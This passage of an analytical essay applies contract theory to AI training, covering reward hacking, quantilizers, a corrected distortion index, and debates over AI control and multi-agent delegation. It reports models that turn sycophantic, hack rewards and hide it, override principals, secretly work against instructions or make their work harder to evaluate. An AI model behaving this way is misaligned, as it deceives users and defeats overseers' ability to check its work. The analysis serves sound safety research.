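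This proves that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. An error that undervalued a mediocre setting, for example, would do no harm. But maximization makes overvaluation especially dangerous, because it selects the state the proxy overvalues most. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimization, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. If one action in 1,000 is a disaster with the top score, a maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% chooses it 1% of the time. Like a weaker bonus, a quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of a good measure to reduce the harm from a bad one.

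### Dividing effort among the qualities of an answer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model most directly. They aim to prove that reward hacking, the usual name in computer science for gaming by an AI system, is inevitable for any trained model, and to predict where it will occur.

They begin with four assumptions that they think no researcher would deny: answers have more than one quality, any evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are qualities, the agent responds to evaluation, and the agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities.

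Each quality *i* has a true weight *w*ᵢ, its value to the principal. If the evaluation covers it, it also has a reward weight *r*ᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing quality with these effective weights:

- *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ if it does not

The agent has partly absorbed the principal's goal, and *λ* is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than that goal, drives its behaviour. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

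Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less than the first-best effort into every quality that the evaluation misses, at least when all qualities get some effort. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is lowest, at 1 − *λ*, for these qualities. If one of them got at least its first-best effort, every other quality would too, and the qualities that the evaluation covers would get more than their first-best effort. Total effort would then exceed the budget.

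This result holds, but it depends on the effective weights as well as the four assumptions. If an answer's score equaled its true value, an agent that maximized the score would reach the first-best, even though the score is a single number and quality has many dimensions. The harm comes from weighting qualities in the wrong proportions, as it did for the teacher. Wang and Huang assume wrong proportions when they give some qualities no reward weight.

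### An index that needs correcting

The ratio of effective to true weight is also Wang and Huang's distortion index. They propose that developers calculate it before releasing a model. They state that when all qualities respond to effort the same way, a quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort, and a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little.

A counterexample shows that this is wrong. Suppose there are three qualities with true weights of 1, *λ* is 0.5, and the value of effort on each quality grows with its square root. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights:

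| Quality | Reward weight | Index | Share of effort | First-best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing tone | 5 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 12% | 33% |
| Admitting uncertainty | None | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

Accuracy has an index above 1, yet it gets about a third of the effort it should. Conversely, if the evaluation covered only tone, with a reward weight of 0.9, tone would have an index of 0.95 but get 64% of the effort.

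This is because an agent with a fixed budget responds only to relative weights, so doubling every effective weight would double every index without changing how the agent divides its effort. Each index should be compared with the root mean square of the indices, which is about 1.87 in the table. Tone is above it, and the other two qualities are below. Wang and Huang also state that a quality with a higher index gets more effort, but this can fail when the true weights are unequal. A quality with a true weight of 4 and an index of 1 gets more effort than one with a true weight of 1 and an index of 2.

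The main proposition still holds, because it depends only on which qualities have the lowest ratio. Developers could also use the index after correcting the threshold. In this example, the agent achieves 82% of the first-best, which is the cosine of the roughly 35-degree angle between the true and effective weights. The teacher's share was the square of the cosine, because the school board also reduced the total effort it paid for.

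Wang and Huang add a fifth assumption to argue that hacking gets worse without limit as a model gains more tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each pair of tools that interact adds a new quality to check, such as whether the model correctly passes results from one to the other. Ten tools that all interact give at least 55 qualities, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. If the developer can check only five qualities per tool, coverage falls from 91% to 10%.

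Coverage does fall, but that doesn't mean distortion grows. If the evaluation covered nothing, the effective weights would all be in the right proportions, and the agent would divide its effort perfectly. Suppose all the true weights are 1, but one quality has an effective weight of 3 and the others have 0.5. The agent achieves 75% of the first-best with three qualities and 99% with 1,000, because one over-rewarded quality matters less among so many. The loss would grow if the reward for that quality increased in proportion to the number of qualities, but the proof doesn't assume this.

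### Evidence from trained models

The multitask model predicts that training will favour whatever the score overweights. Wang and Huang give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If the people who compare answers can't tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing them.

Observed behaviour is consistent with this. Neth cites Williams and colleagues (2025) as evidence that user feedback makes language models sycophantic and deceptive because users like such answers. Neth also cites Chen and colleagues (2025) on models that hack rewards in coding and problem-solving and obscure the fact that they do. Wang and colleagues (2026) also found reward hacking in experiments on methods that steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. Bounding the reward reduced the hacking.

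The bound's effect supports the idea that a weaker incentive limits gaming. But the direction of the other results is weak evidence for the multitask model in particular, because observers infer the distortion from the outcome, as they did with the exams in India and Kenya.

With language models, researchers could avoid this circularity. They have the reward model, so they can calculate how its score responds to each quality and predict which qualities will suffer before they train the language model. They can also repeat the training with a different reward strength, which a school board could not do with the same teachers. Wang and Huang propose experiments of this kind, including one that gives the same model more tools and measures qualities that the evaluation leaves out. To define the goal, researchers would still have to ask experts or users how much each quality is worth, and those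 judgments may contain the same errors as the reward model.

### Training is not payment

The multitask model's known measure and limited resources fit this case best, while its agent fits less well. A teacher has her own aims before the school board offers her a bonus, and the bonus gives her a reason to drill her students. Training, by contrast, changes what the language model tends to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that although an AI system's goal comes from its designer, a conflict still arises once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

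A language model may end up behaving like the teacher who is paid a bonus, but the teacher can stop drilling when the bonus ends. The model keeps its habits after training, when nobody is scoring its answers, until further training changes them. In this respect the developer is more like the breeder of laying hens than the school board.

The cost of effort also has no clear equivalent. The nearest one in the standard training objective is the penalty for moving away from the base model, but the developer sets that penalty herself and doesn't have to compensate the model for it. There is also no participation constraint. Contract theorists usually recommend weakening a distorted reward because the principal has to compensate the agent for misdirected effort, and that reason mostly disappears here. The remaining reason is the one shown in the table of good answers and tricks, where a stronger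 reward produces worse answers.

The most serious gap is actions that the designer never listed, because a more capable system can find more of them. Carroll's result about unknown actions doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the job-training centres, because it requires the principal to observe her goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses this problem without contract theory. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she values. Under the same conditions, an incompetent agent is safe. If they acted at random, a humanoid robot would fall over and a coding system would struggle to get a single change accepted into a power grid's software. Limiting the agent's capabilities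 by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough agent would also put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Such an agent would alter the measure itself, as a drug alters the brain's reward signal.

### The dispute over agency models

Economists and AI researchers have argued about how much can be learned from these models about more powerful systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano fears that machine learning will make easily measured goals ever easier to pursue, until people lose control of where society is heading. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that this doesn't fit the principal-agent literature, which has not shown that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things equal. He suggests, for example, that a twelve-year-old king would not obviously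 be better off with stupid advisers. Most principal-agent models assume perfectly rational agents, and these agents typically gain only modest agency rents, the extra gains that agents make because principals cannot see everything they know and do.

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* argues that the models usually assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they rule out unpleasant surprises by assumption and can't show that surprises are unlikely. It reports that an extensive search turned up only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. It adds that small changes in assumptions greatly change the results, and that most models assume contracts can be enforced. Stuart Armstrong made the point about contracts earlier, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, arguing that we cannot count on institutions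 to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

One reader objected that the contract with an AI system stands for the motives its designers give it, not a legal agreement, and that the system enforces it strictly in that sense. This is a fair point about enforcement, but strict enforcement makes the problem of gaps worse, because a system that strictly follows an incomplete reward will do whatever the gaps allow.

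According to the post, economists probably could not fix the problem by adding unknown actions to their models, because the results would follow almost directly from whichever actions they added. Hanson disagreed in the comments, noting that real principals are often unaware of things too. He has a point, since the Department of Labor did not foresee how training centres would choose their dates. But the models that best describe such discoveries are about learning and do not predict which trick will come next.

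Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue for applying the theory to systems in which one language model delegates tasks to others. The supervising model cannot see everything that the others have read or computed, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. They also cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them. In the theory's terms, a model that secretly works against its instructions is a case of hidden action, and one that appears trustworthy until its developers release it is a case of hidden type.

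These labels connect the problem to known remedies such as monitoring, screening and audits. But Rauba and colleagues concede that "contract" is not well defined for a language model, and they leave the design of suitable incentives to future research. Incentives can work on a model already in use only if the model responds to them, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a 2023 experiment, Phelps and Ranson gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a shopping task in which a principal's interests conflicted with other aims. Both models sometimes overrode the principal's objectives. The more advanced GPT-4 adjusted less to changes in who knew what, although in contract theory a rational agent would exploit such changes.

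The theory may be more useful for dividing up work. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a designer who can reward only broad features of an output and who combines the outputs of several copies of one model. Suppose she wants a reading list of ten specialist papers, five on each of two topics, but can reward only how well the list covers each topic. A specialist paper adds 1 to the coverage of its own topic, while a general survey adds 0.6 to both. A list of ten surveys scores 6 on each topic, while the list she wants scores only 5. No reward for coverage can get one model to produce that list, because the surveys score higher on both topics. But she can ask one copy for five papers on the first topic and another for five on the second, then combine the results.

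Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommended grouping tasks into separate jobs when one bonus would distort the mix. Dividing the work corrects a bad balance among qualities the designer can reward, but it does not improve a quality that none of her rewards reflects, such as whether the papers are any good. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan illustrate their results with recent GPT models in a simple version of the reference task.
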